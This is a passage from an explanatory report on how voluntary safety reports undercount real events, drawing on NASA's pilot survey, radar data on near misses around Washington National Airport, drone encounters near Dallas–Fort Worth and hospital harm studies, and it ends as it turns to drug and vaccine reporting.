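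NASA wanted to detect a 20% change in a rate from one year to the next with 95% confidence. If events are independent and flying stays constant, this takes about 210 reported events in one year and 250 in the next, a difference of about twice its standard error, √(210 + 250). With 7,000 interviews a year, reaching those counts requires the event to happen to about 3% of pilots within two months. The contractor's simulations suggested that 8,000 interviews a year would be enough for roughly half the questions. A statistician who had worked with the team estimated that complete engine failure would require about 40,000 pilots.

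### The dispute over the results

Battelle, NASA's contractor, combined the survey's rates with national traffic statistics to estimate how many events happened nationwide, but the estimates did not match the FAA's figures. FAA officials objected that the answers rested on pilots' perceptions and asked for extensive changes to the questions. NASA refused most of the changes because new wording would disrupt the tracking of trends. NASA set up working groups to judge the data but never gave them the raw answers, and the groups disbanded without agreeing. Interviewing ended in December 2004. In January 2007 NASA gave an internet version of the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, which never fully put it into use.

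That October, the Associated Press reported that NASA was withholding the results. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the AP's unnamed source said that pilots had reported at least twice as many bird strikes, near midair collisions and runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people wrongly on a runway) as other government systems showed. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told a House committee that the data probably contained confidential commercial information and that nobody had peer-reviewed the research. SpaceNews reported that he also doubted the numbers because, taken at face value, they meant that unruly passengers forced four unplanned landings a day, which he said was not happening.

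NASA posted 16,000 pages of survey data on New Year's Eve. AIN's *NASA Releases Pilot Survey Results* (2008) described the data as heavily redacted and said NASA did not intend to analyse them. The FAA had already dismissed the $11.3 million survey as "anecdotal evidence", according to AVweb's *FAA Blunts NASA Safety Data*. The survey collected 25,000 sets of answers from a random sample, so "anecdotal" is the wrong term, but the FAA had a point about perception.

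Even if the source was right, a twofold gap does not show that the FAA missed half the events. Interviewers asked about every bird strike, but the FAA required reports only of those that caused significant damage, as GAO points out. For near collisions and runway incursions, some of the gap may come from double counting.

### Several pilots, one event

A Flight Safety Foundation (2008) editorial asked whether two pilots' reports of a runway incursion mean two incidents or one. Counting both reports overstates the number of incidents, but it doesn't distort the rate if each flight is also counted once per pilot. Suppose that 1,000 flights have two pilots each and that one flight hits a bird. Interviewing all the pilots would produce reports of two bird strikes and 2,000 flights, which gives the correct rate of one per 1,000. Multiplying that rate by the actual number of flights gives one bird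 strike.

The errors stop cancelling when crews differ in size. If we add 1,000 long-haul flights with four pilots each and no bird strikes, the interviewers have two reported strikes in 6,000 legs, or one per 3,000, but the true rate is one per 2,000 flights. The estimate is too low because long-haul flights carry more pilots and so are counted more often.

Events that involve two aircraft cause a different error. When two airliners nearly collide, both flights have had a near collision, so the rate per flight is correct, but multiplying it by the number of flights counts the event twice. This could produce a twofold gap for near collisions between airliners, but not for those between an airliner and a private aircraft, because the private pilot would not normally be in the airline survey.

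GAO suggests dividing each report by the number of crew members who might have seen the event, so that a bird strike reported from a three-person cockpit counts as a third. This requires knowing the crew size, but interviewers had not asked which aircraft each event happened in, to protect pilots' identities. Crew size would have been fairly easy to estimate for the pilots who had flown only one model, about three-quarters of the total. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*, Krosnick said that NASA had removed too much from the public data for a proper correction.

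### Errors in the answers

Random selection kept pilots' motives for filing a report out of the data, but their answers still depended on how they understood the questions. Interviewers asked about "commercial" flying, and some pilots included flights in business jets. *Analysis of NAOMS Questionnaires*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2009 assessment, explains that this matters because the fatal accident rate of charter and commuter operators from 1989 to 2008 was more than 33 times that of scheduled airlines, and the questionnaire did not link events to the type of operation.

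Such a mixture can create a false trend. Suppose an event happens once per 1,000 airline flights and ten times per 1,000 charter flights. If charters fall from 10% to 5% of the flights in the survey, the overall rate drops 24%, from 1.9 to 1.45 per 1,000, even though neither kind of flying has become safer. That drop is larger than the change NASA hoped to detect.

Pilots rarely have the facts needed to answer some of the questions. A pilot who sees signs of engine failure in the cockpit may learn only from a later inspection, or never, that a component had failed and the engine was sound. Pilots also had to judge whether another aircraft had come within 500 feet, and whether hazardous cargo had complied with rules they had no duty to know. When the FAA made a similar criticism, GAO replied that a pilot need not know why an event occurred to report that it did. That is true of a bird strike,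 but whether an event counts as an engine failure depends on its cause.

Other questions were vague. The pilots on the National Research Council's committee could not agree on what counted as a "hard landing." One question combined approaches that were too high with approaches that were too fast, so an answer of three could mean any mixture of the two.

A few implausible answers also distorted the totals. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* reports that 161 pilots described 541 landings without clearance. One pilot accounted for 303 of them but had flown fewer than 14 legs. Three others reported 30, 20 and 10. Another pilot reported 30 total engine failures. Either the pilots gave wrong answers or the interviewers mistyped them. The interviewing software had few checks because NASA did not want to second-guess pilots.

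Deleting such answers requires choosing a cut-off, and the choice can change the rate threefold. The 303 landings are impossible, but ten are only unlikely. The total is 541 with every answer included, 238 without the 303, and 178 without all four high answers. According to the National Academies' *The Redacted Data and Their Limitations*, Battelle removed 322 doubtful responses, and NASA's first public release replaced unusually high counts with the next closest value. A later release restored the raw counts, but it sometimes used 7, 8 and 9 as codes for missing answers, and these could also be real counts.

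### Levels and trends

GAO concluded in 2009 that NASA had followed accepted principles in designing the survey, that later decisions had complicated the analysis, and that the project was a "successful proof of concept". Later that year, the National Research Council approved of several parts of the design but recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Council's committee had only the redacted data, which gave the year of each interview but not the month, and its advice applied only to those data.

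The designers, who had the full data, replied in the 2012 report and in articles over the next two years that the survey could reliably detect changes over time and that they had never designed it to measure absolute safety. Connors and colleagues found enough events to analyse 43 of the 91 questions. Between 2002 and 2004, 27 of the 43 rates showed no significant trend, 14 fell and two rose. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant trends among 43 questions, so most of the 16 significant trends probably reflect real changes in what pilots reported.

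Some of the patterns in the survey data also make sense. Bird strikes peaked in summer and autumn. GAO reports that pilots left the cockpit to deal with passengers far less often after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The National Research Council accepted that a constant bias cancels out of a trend, so the dispute is about whether the biases were constant. The designers tested one bias by comparing pilots who met the selection criteria with airline pilots who did not, and the trends were similar for most questions. They lacked the data to run the same test for pilots who had left the public register. A shift towards safer kinds of flying, or a gradual change in what pilots thought worth mentioning, could also have lowered many rates at once. The trends are most believable for common events that pilots can easily recognise, such as bird strikes.

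To interpret voluntary reports, however, analysts need to know how many events occurred as well as the trend. Suppose that ASRS receives reports of 1,000 distinct altitude deviations and a survey estimates that 10,000 occurred, so the estimated reporting probability is 10%. If pilots had forgotten half of the events, the true probability would be 5%, and if the survey had counted every event twice, it would be 20%. Even this fourfold range would be narrower than any NASA could estimate from ASRS alone. The project's staff recommended checking some of the survey's results against ASRS and the FAA's bird-strike database, but the project ended before anyone did so.

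## Near misses at Washington National Airport, reported and measured

Radar can record near misses whether or not anyone reports them, so it can supply the kind of reference count that NASA had hoped to get from its pilot survey. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter flying south along the Potomac River collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, compared near-miss reports with radar counts for the airspace around the airport only after this collision.

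The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path with a 200-foot altitude limit beside the airport. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at that limit over the east bank would have been about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path to runway 33, and closer if it strayed over the water.

Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls with helicopters near the airport for years. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS about a collision alert while approaching to land. The pilot thought the cause was a helicopter about 300 feet below, which controllers had never mentioned, and suggested timing arrivals to keep airplanes and helicopters apart. Other reports described helicopters flying too high and conflicts on the approach to runway 33. These reports documented the hazard but did not establish how often airplanes and helicopters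 came close to each other.

### Reported and detected encounters

The NTSB compared airline pilots' reports with counts from automatic systems. The last column of the table shows the monthly number of pilot reports divided by the monthly number in each row.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Number | Per month | Pilot reports ÷ this count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 | |
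| Radar flight paths | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of arriving or departing airplanes | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Ground receivers | Collision-avoidance alerts within 10 nautical miles, whatever the other aircraft | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 366 | 15.3 | 10% |
| Radar screening | Commercial airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 | 0.4% |

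The pilot reports come from the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which airline employees report to a committee of company, union and FAA representatives. A report the committee accepts cannot be the basis for discipline. The 348 encounters come from a system that joins radar data into complete flight paths. The FAA uses this system mainly to study efficiency.

The alerts come from collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft. When another aircraft gets close, the equipment sounds a warning called a traffic advisory. If the danger grows, the equipment issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Receivers on the ground can pick up resolution advisories. The table includes only resolution advisories.

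The largest count comes from Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), software that scans radar data for aircraft within 8.33 nautical miles of each other. For each pair, it calculates a risk index from their current distance, how close their paths will bring them and how fast they are closing. It sends encounters that cross a threshold to human reviewers.

The 15,214 encounters came from radar, so no pilot had to decide to report them. They average 390 a month over 39 months, the figure that the NTSB attributes to ARIA in its final analysis. Early accounts in March 2025 described the encounters as coming from a voluntary system, which could suggest that pilots had sent in thousands of warnings. The confusion probably arose because the data reached investigators through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), a partnership that airlines join and supply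 with data voluntarily.

The average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet is doubtful. The 348 encounters from January 2018 to February 2025, a span of 86 months, would average 4.0 a month. The NTSB gives an average of 65.6 a month for the 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet in the same data. Both averages fit 62 months of data. The 24-month difference suggests that analysts left out two whole years, perhaps the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, but the final report does not explain it. If the count covers all 86 months, the ratio in the table rises from 27% to 37%.

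### Why the ratios are not reporting probabilities

The three ratios in the last column differ by a factor of 70, so they can't be read as the chance that a pilot reports a close encounter. Other counts in the final report widen the range further. Airlines' flight data included 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters from 2021 through 2024, or 1.6 a month, which would give a ratio of 92%. Radar also found 85 encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically between October 2021 and December 2024. There were also 85 pilot reports, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that pilots reported every encounter.

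Much of the spread comes from the thresholds. The NTSB uses "close call" for an encounter that somebody perceived as potentially unsafe, and sets no fixed distance. Many of the 15,214 encounters may not have seemed unsafe to anyone. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, and the radar counts don't show when pilots were doing this. A helicopter pilot who passes half a mile from an airliner, as agreed with the controller, has no reason to file a report. The FAA's definition of a near midair collision includes encounters at less than 500 feet, so the 500-foot count is much closer to the right denominator for those events.

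The counts also cover different areas and aircraft. The 500-foot count includes only helicopters on two routes, while the alert count includes conflicts between two airplanes. Analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 alerts, and 56 of those aircraft were helicopters. If helicopters caused the same share of all the alerts, they would have caused about seven a month, and the ratio would be 21% instead of 10%.

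Even that correction is unreliable because the identified alerts are not a random sample. Aircraft that don't broadcast their position are harder to identify afterwards, and the Army helicopter in the collision was not broadcasting. Nearly all of the 56 identified helicopters belonged to police or medical operators, although the military made 79% of helicopter flights on the routes near the airport from January 2024 through January 2025. Military helicopters may have caused many of the alerts that analysts could not trace.

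The periods also differ. The alert count begins in 2023, but the pilot reports begin in February 2020, so they include the worst of the pandemic, when far fewer airliners were flying.

Even if the thresholds, areas and periods matched, the reports might not describe the encounters in the denominator. If half of the 85 reports concerned helicopters that were on other routes or stayed more than 500 feet away, the ratio for 500-foot encounters would fall from 27% to 13%. It would fall further if a captain and a first officer sometimes both reported the same encounter. To estimate the reporting probability, an analyst would have to look for a report of each encounter on radar. The NTSB could not do this because it had only summaries of the pilot reports, without identifying details. It did not calculate a reporting probability, and concluded only that reporting systems are unlikely to capture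 every event.

### Encounters missing from the automatic counts

The automatic systems also systematically miss some events. Collision-avoidance equipment suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent because they would produce too many false alarms near the ground. The crew of the PSA jet heard a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but they were too low to receive an instruction to climb. The two aircraft met at about 278 feet. A count of resolution advisories therefore leaves out the encounters closest to the runway. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk in the alerts near bridges farther up and down the river, but they could not tell from these data what was happening beside the airport.

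Dividing by the number of flights did not solve the problem. From February 2020 through February 2025, there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near Washington National, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. This rate made the airport look safer than average, but it combined every kind of conflict and left out the last few hundred feet of each approach, so it could not show the unusual danger there from helicopters passing under airplanes about to land.

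Traffic advisories continue at lower altitudes. Helicopters caused 5,328 of the advisories in airlines' flight data from 2021 through 2024, or 111 a month. About half of the airliners using the airport did not record advisories. If those airliners received as many as the rest, the total was about 220 a month.

### Why the FAA missed the warning

The FAA had access to most of these data before the collision, and its officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. The national monitoring had not identified Washington as unusual, partly because it combined all traffic at each airport rather than separating out helicopters.

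The FAA also judged encounters one at a time. ARIA sent its reviewers 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. A close pass under approved visual separation may break no rule, so reviewers could have judged every case correctly and still missed that similar cases kept happening over the same stretch of river. A manager in the FAA's eastern region told investigators that reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports, and that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently.

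Nobody routinely totaled the encounters. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process that combined reviews of individual encounters with analysis of the totals, but withdrew it for revision after three months. A map of the radar encounters, which the NTSB obtained after the accident, shows several clusters, including one at the accident site.

The reports were also easy to overlook. Of the 16,116 reports that airline pilots filed about the airport in the same period, those 85 close calls with helicopters made up 0.5%. Among controllers' mandatory reports for the airport, the share was 0.05%, or 90 of 172,518. An analyst who ranked hazards by their share of reports would have put this one near the bottom. PSA Airlines, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all told the NTSB that the safety data had not alerted them to a heightened risk of midair collision there.

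Some controllers saw the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 close to the site of the 2025 accident, tower staff formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or eliminating that section of Route 4 and asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused to mark them because it uses the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why the route stayed where it was.

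A quality control specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to January 2022 told the NTSB that management often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said that aircraft often came closer than the rules allow, that these events largely went unreported, and that she had faced retaliation for raising concerns. She spoke to investigators only after retiring. Staff were required to report some of the events she described, so a legal requirement does not guarantee a complete count.

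Controllers gave a more favourable account, saying they felt comfortable using their voluntary programme. The NTSB regarded the 520 reports they filed from 2011 to 2023 as support for this. The count is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many events they could have reported. Only 26 of the 520 reports concerned close calls between airplanes and helicopters.

The Army's near-miss database contained 24 events from October 2019 through February 2025, none near Washington National. Yet radar showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the northern section of Route 4, where the collision happened, exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB found little sign that fear kept Army pilots from reporting. Some pilots probably never knew they had come too close. When a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment triggers an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's crew gets no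 alert, and the FAA had no established process for telling them.

### Drones near Dallas–Fort Worth

Around Washington, the automatic systems mostly counted more events than pilots reported, but a study of drones in Texas found the reverse. In *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair Collisions*, Wallace, Winter and colleagues (2023) used a receiver on the roof of a hotel at Dallas–Fort Worth International Airport to pick up the radio links of drones made by DJI, the dominant manufacturer. They compared the drones' positions with those that aircraft broadcast over about 35 months. The receiver detected 459,549 drone flights, and in 24 cases a drone and an aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.

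The FAA also collects reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots. The yearly totals for the entries labelled Dallas, Fort Worth or Dallas–Fort Worth compare with the near collisions as follows:

| Year | Sighting reports | Near collisions found from position data |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 64 | 2 (from August 22) |
| 2019 | 71 | 1 |
| 2020 | 66 | 14 |
| 2021 | 70 | 7 (to July 31) |

In 2019 and 2020 together, there were 137 drone sighting reports and 15 near collisions. That ratio, about nine to one, can't be a reporting probability because it exceeds one. Pilots can report a drone that is nowhere near them, and the object sometimes turns out to be a bird or a balloon. Earlier studies classed between 3.2% and 35.5% of such reports as near collisions, a wide range partly because they defined the term differently.

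The receiver could detect only DJI drones, and estimates of DJI's market share ranged from 54% to 80%. Pilots can also easily fail to see a small drone. Ten of the 11 near collisions with airliners happened when the airliner was below 500 feet, where pilots have little time to look for drones. The yearly totals don't show how many of the 24 near collisions were reported.

The trends also differ, with near collisions rising from one in 2019 to 14 in 2020 while sighting reports fell slightly. But a single drone on the approach to one runway caused eight of the 14 within 84 minutes, and another caused three on successive days. Aircraft around the airport were also not generally required to broadcast their positions until January 2020, so Wallace and colleagues probably missed some earlier encounters. A new broadcasting rule can raise the number of near collisions detected, just as a new reporting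 channel can raise the number of reports.

The distances are also approximate, because the software compared positions from the same ten-second interval, in which an airliner coming in to land can travel more than 2,000 feet.

### What the FAA has done since

The FAA restricted helicopters around Washington National immediately after the collision, and in March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. In April it published an analysis that used radar flight paths, collision-avoidance alerts and near-collision data to look for conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes. The analysis did not cover Washington. In January 2026 the FAA told the NTSB that it had since studied the Washington airspace in depth and removed Routes 4 and 6, but it had not given the NTSB that study when the final report came out. The FAA also said it had audited its helicopter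 charts nationwide and aimed to finish the necessary updates by October 29, 2026.

In November 2026, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that a committee still saw safety gaps in Washington's airspace, including an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements for routes.

In letters to the FAA and the Army, the NTSB (2026) recommended changes that would make future counts easier to interpret. It asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or an alert. It recommended that the Army ask its helicopter pilots what keeps them from reporting. With a fixed definition and a count of flights, analysts could calculate each airport's rate of close encounters and follow it over time. They would still need pilots' accounts to learn why the encounters happened, since radar doesn't show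 whether one pilot had seen the other.

The FAA has also begun to apply AI to these data, and for the investigation it used a model to categorise reports of close calls near Washington. The summary listed evasive action after alerts, complex airspace, poor communication, abandoned landings and conflicts on the approach to runway 33. When NTSB staff read 13 ASRS reports themselves, they also found helicopters flying above their limits and controllers handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time. Both happened on the night of the collision. The model had worked from different reports, so it did not necessarily overlook these problems. Its summary did not give the number of reports behind each theme, so readers can use it to identify hazards but not to rank them by frequency.

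In June 2026 the FAA announced a more ambitious use. Werner (2026) wrote in *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* that the models will hopefully identify locations with more problems than normal, so that the FAA can direct guidance, investment or upgrades there. The results will depend on what the FAA counts as a problem and which denominator it uses to calculate rates. If the models use voluntary reports, they may identify the places where people report most readily. If they use resolution advisories per flight, they could miss an airport like Washington National, whose rate was below the national average in the years before the collision.

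## Hospital incident reports compared with patient records

In hospitals, reviewers can make the event-by-event check that the NTSB could not. They can search patients' medical records for signs of harm, then ask the hospital whether anyone filed a report about each case. Staff keep these records whether or not they file incident reports, so a record review can provide a reference count of harmful events.

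### How reviewers find harm in a chart

Reading every page of every chart takes too long, so many hospitals use a shortcut called the Global Trigger Tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, developed it in 2003. A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, describe the procedure:

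1. The hospital draws ten charts at random every two weeks from adult patients who stayed at least 24 hours.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, look through each chart for triggers. They spend at most 20 minutes on a chart, so they will not find everything.
3. When they find a trigger, they read further to decide whether the patient came to harm.
4. They grade any harm on a scale from E (temporary harm that needed treatment) to I (death).
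5. A physician checks their conclusions and answers their questions.

Harm here means an unintended physical injury that medical care contributed to and that led to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or to death. It counts whether or not anyone made a mistake. For example, a stroke caused by bleeding in a patient on blood thinners counts, but a stroke caused by untreated high blood pressure does not, because the tool covers only harm from care that staff gave.

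Chart reviews that count only harm exclude near misses, which make up much of what staff report. According to Griffin and Resar, 90% to 95% of reported errors harm nobody. Comparing incident reports with charts therefore tests how well staff report harm, which is a small part of what they report.

### Three methods on the same charts

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined 795 randomly chosen admissions to three large American hospitals in October 2004. It compared the Global Trigger Tool with the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems and with the Patient Safety Indicators, an automated search of the diagnosis codes hospitals enter at discharge. Together, the three methods found 393 harmful events.

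| Hospital | Global Trigger Tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 161 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 92 | 13 | 3 |
| C | 101 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports covered four of the events, or 1%, at hospitals that had won outside recognition for their safety work. Two of the four caused permanent harm, but none was among the 22 events in which the patient died or needed an intervention to stay alive.

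The reports would also have misled anyone comparing the hospitals. Hospital A had no reports and hospital B had three, but all three hospitals had similar rates of harm, between 89 and 106 events per 1,000 patient days.

The three totals in the table add up to exactly 393. Either no two methods found the same event, or Classen and colleagues credited each event to only one method; they don't explain which in their main article. If they credited shared events to the Global Trigger Tool, staff may have reported more than four events. But at hospital A, where a separate team read everything available on each patient, voluntary reports had identified none of the patients that team found had been harmed.

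The definition of harm also affects the result. Classen and colleagues found harm in 33% of admissions, while older American studies with narrower definitions found it in 3% to 4%. A broad definition adds events that few people would think of reporting, much as the widest radar screen near Washington included encounters that worried nobody. The study also had a conflict of interest, since the institute that developed the tool provided part of the funding and every author had ties to the institute.

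### Which harms staff report

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), covered many more hospitals. HHS OIG, which audits Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses searched the charts with a modified Global Trigger Tool, and coders looked for diagnoses that patients had acquired in hospital. Physicians then reviewed 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 harmful events.

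HHS OIG sent each hospital the patient's identity and a description of the event, and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or about 14% (95% interval 10% to 18%). The true figure may be somewhat higher, because hospitals had to find two-year-old reports and may have worried about liability. Of the 40 captured events, 29 (10% of the 293) were in general reporting systems, and 11 were in specialised systems, such as infection logs, that the hospital's central safety staff could not see directly.

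Among harmful events, HHS OIG found no sign that health workers were more likely to report the worse ones. Hospitals had captured 13% of the more serious events and 14% of the temporary ones, and only two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. Health workers may well report harm more readily than near misses, as earlier research found.

The type of harm mattered much more. The last column of the table below gives a simple 95% range for the reporting probability, calculated from the counts.

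| Type of harm | Events found | Events captured | Share captured | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| Less severe pressure ulcer (bedsore) | 19 | 5 | 26% | 9–51% |
| Delirium or mental change from medication | 29 | 7 | 24% | 10–44% |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 | 12% | 1–36% |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |

The numbers are small, but the ranges for falls and fluid overload are far apart. Falls made up 2% of the harmful events and 13% of the captured ones. Fluid overload made up 8% of the harmful events but appeared in none of the 40 reports. Weighting each report by the inverse of its reporting probability can't correct this omission, because there are no fluid overload reports to weight.

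Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at one moment and often in front of somebody. Fluid overload is harder to notice because it develops gradually and can look like part of the patient's illness. Some administrators told HHS OIG they feared that under-reporting would direct resources towards falls and away from slower harms such as blood clots. Incident reporting systems had captured none of the five cases of clots in the deep veins or lungs. Of the 40 events they did capture, 16 came to light through routine assessments or screening, including five through examinations of patients' skin.

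Administrators also explained why staff had not reported the other 253 events. They believed staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Reasons included the lack of a visible error (12%) and harm that was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), slight or soon corrected (11%), or very common (8%). In 5% of events, symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home.

A further 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report. If people do leave reporting to each other, additional witnesses raise the chance of a report by less than the calculation for independent witnesses suggests.

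These explanations are managers' guesses, made long after the event, and managers may be reluctant to suggest that staff were afraid of them. Still, the explanations resemble the reasons the Dutch plant operators gave for their own behavior.

### The 2025 follow-up

HHS OIG repeated the comparison with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The sample contained 770 Medicare patients and 299 harmful events, according to OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025). Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, compared with 86% ten years earlier, which the trade publication TechTarget called an improvement.

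The two figures measure different things, although hospitals may also have improved. The 2012 study counted events in incident reporting systems, including the specialised ones. The later study counted events in "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". Surveillance can include software that flags an abnormal laboratory result without anyone filing a report. Hospitals already had other ways of finding harm in the earlier period. Of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 study, 18 also used chart reviews and 17 screened administrative data. The 51% therefore doesn't estimate the probability that an event is reported voluntarily, which could be much lower.

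The two studies also show that a trend in captured events can mislead. Reviewers found about 39 harmful events per 100 patients in both samples, of which hospitals captured about five in 2008 and 20 in 2018. An analyst with only the captured events would conclude that harm had almost quadrupled, when it had not changed if the reviewers' standards were similar in both years.

Staff judgement remained a large obstacle. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. A companion study by HHS OIG, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 captured events they were legally required to report to state or federal authorities.

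### Errors in the chart review

Chart reviewers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Griffin and Resar warn that inconsistency can grow with the number of reviewers, and advise teams to meet about once a month to resolve differences over what counts as harm and how severe it was. At hospital A, the tool identified 94.9% of the patients whom the separate team judged to have been harmed, and no others, but Classen and colleagues note that there is no accepted gold standard. Reviewers can't find harm that nobody wrote down, and researchers who watch care directly find more of this harm.

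Plausible errors of this kind would not change the main finding of the 2012 study. If the physicians found only 80% of the harm, and staff reported none of the rest, the reporting probability would fall from 14% to 11%. If a fifth of the unreported events were not really harm, it would rise to 17%. The errors matter more in comparisons between hospitals, because a hospital that keeps fuller notes will seem to harm more patients.

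### Comparing hospitals in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) began collecting incident reports nationally in 2003, and regulators later used reporting rates to help judge how safe hospitals were. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the rates were suitable for this. The database held 5.9 million reports from 148 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. In 2011 the median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

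A trust with a high rate may harm more patients, or its staff may be more willing to report. If reports mainly reflected harm, trusts with high rates should have more deaths than expected, less satisfied patients and more negligence claims. If reports mainly reflected openness, the rates should rise with staff's confidence in how the trust handles reports. Howell and colleagues calculated these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

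| Measure for each trust | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' condition | −0.01 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
| Trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| Trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 |
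| Trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

With this many trusts, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.16 in either direction. None of the first four exceeds that, so the data don't support the idea that high reporting rates indicate more harm. The last five all exceed it and suggest that higher rates reflect openness, but they are weak. The strongest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how trusts rank on reporting.

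Harm may still affect reporting despite the near-zero correlation with deaths. In the model of expected records, a trust with 1,000 events and a 10% reporting probability produces 100 reports, as does a trust with 500 events and a 20% probability. If safer trusts report more readily, the two effects can cancel out. The death rate is also a crude measure of safety because it includes deaths that no hospital could have prevented. The rate of reported deaths correlated slightly more strongly with the death rate (0.16), perhaps because a death is harder to overlook than most incidents.

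Howell and colleagues conclude that trusts with more reports had fewer negligence claims, but neither their simple correlation nor their regression supports this at the usual 5% significance level. When they counted only reports of harm, trusts with more claims had significantly more reports. More patients may have been harmed at those trusts, or, as Howell and colleagues suggest, staff may document an injury more carefully when they expect the patient to sue.

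They advise against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety, citing a 2007 review of patients' notes by Sari and colleagues in which the national system had recorded only 5% of harmful errors. In its *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), NHS England gives similar advice about Learn from Patient Safety Events, which fully replaced the old system in 2024. It tells users not to interpret a low rate as safe, because it may reflect under-recording, or a high rate as unsafe, because it may reflect a more open culture.

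Between January and March 2026, acute trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Patients' actual risk of an incident is unlikely to differ 14-fold between general hospitals, so a very low reported rate is a good reason to ask whether staff feel able to report.

The change of system also disrupted the national trend. In NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* (2026), the monthly average of recorded fatal incidents rose from 558 before the switch to 1,273 after it, an increase of 128%, while incidents without harm rose by 3%. NHS England considers a real increase in harm unlikely. Trusts used to check the recorded level of harm before uploading their reports in batches, but records now arrive immediately, and some come from staff who are still learning the new categories.

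## Reports of harm from drugs and vaccines

Drug regulators can rarely compare reports with patients' charts, as the hospital studies did, and they often don't know how many people took a product. They have therefore developed statistical methods for finding signs of danger in the reports alone. These methods have helped detect real harms, but estimating risk still requires data from outside the reports.

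### Who reports and who must

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). It also runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An adverse event is any health problem that follows a drug or vaccine, whether or not the product caused it.

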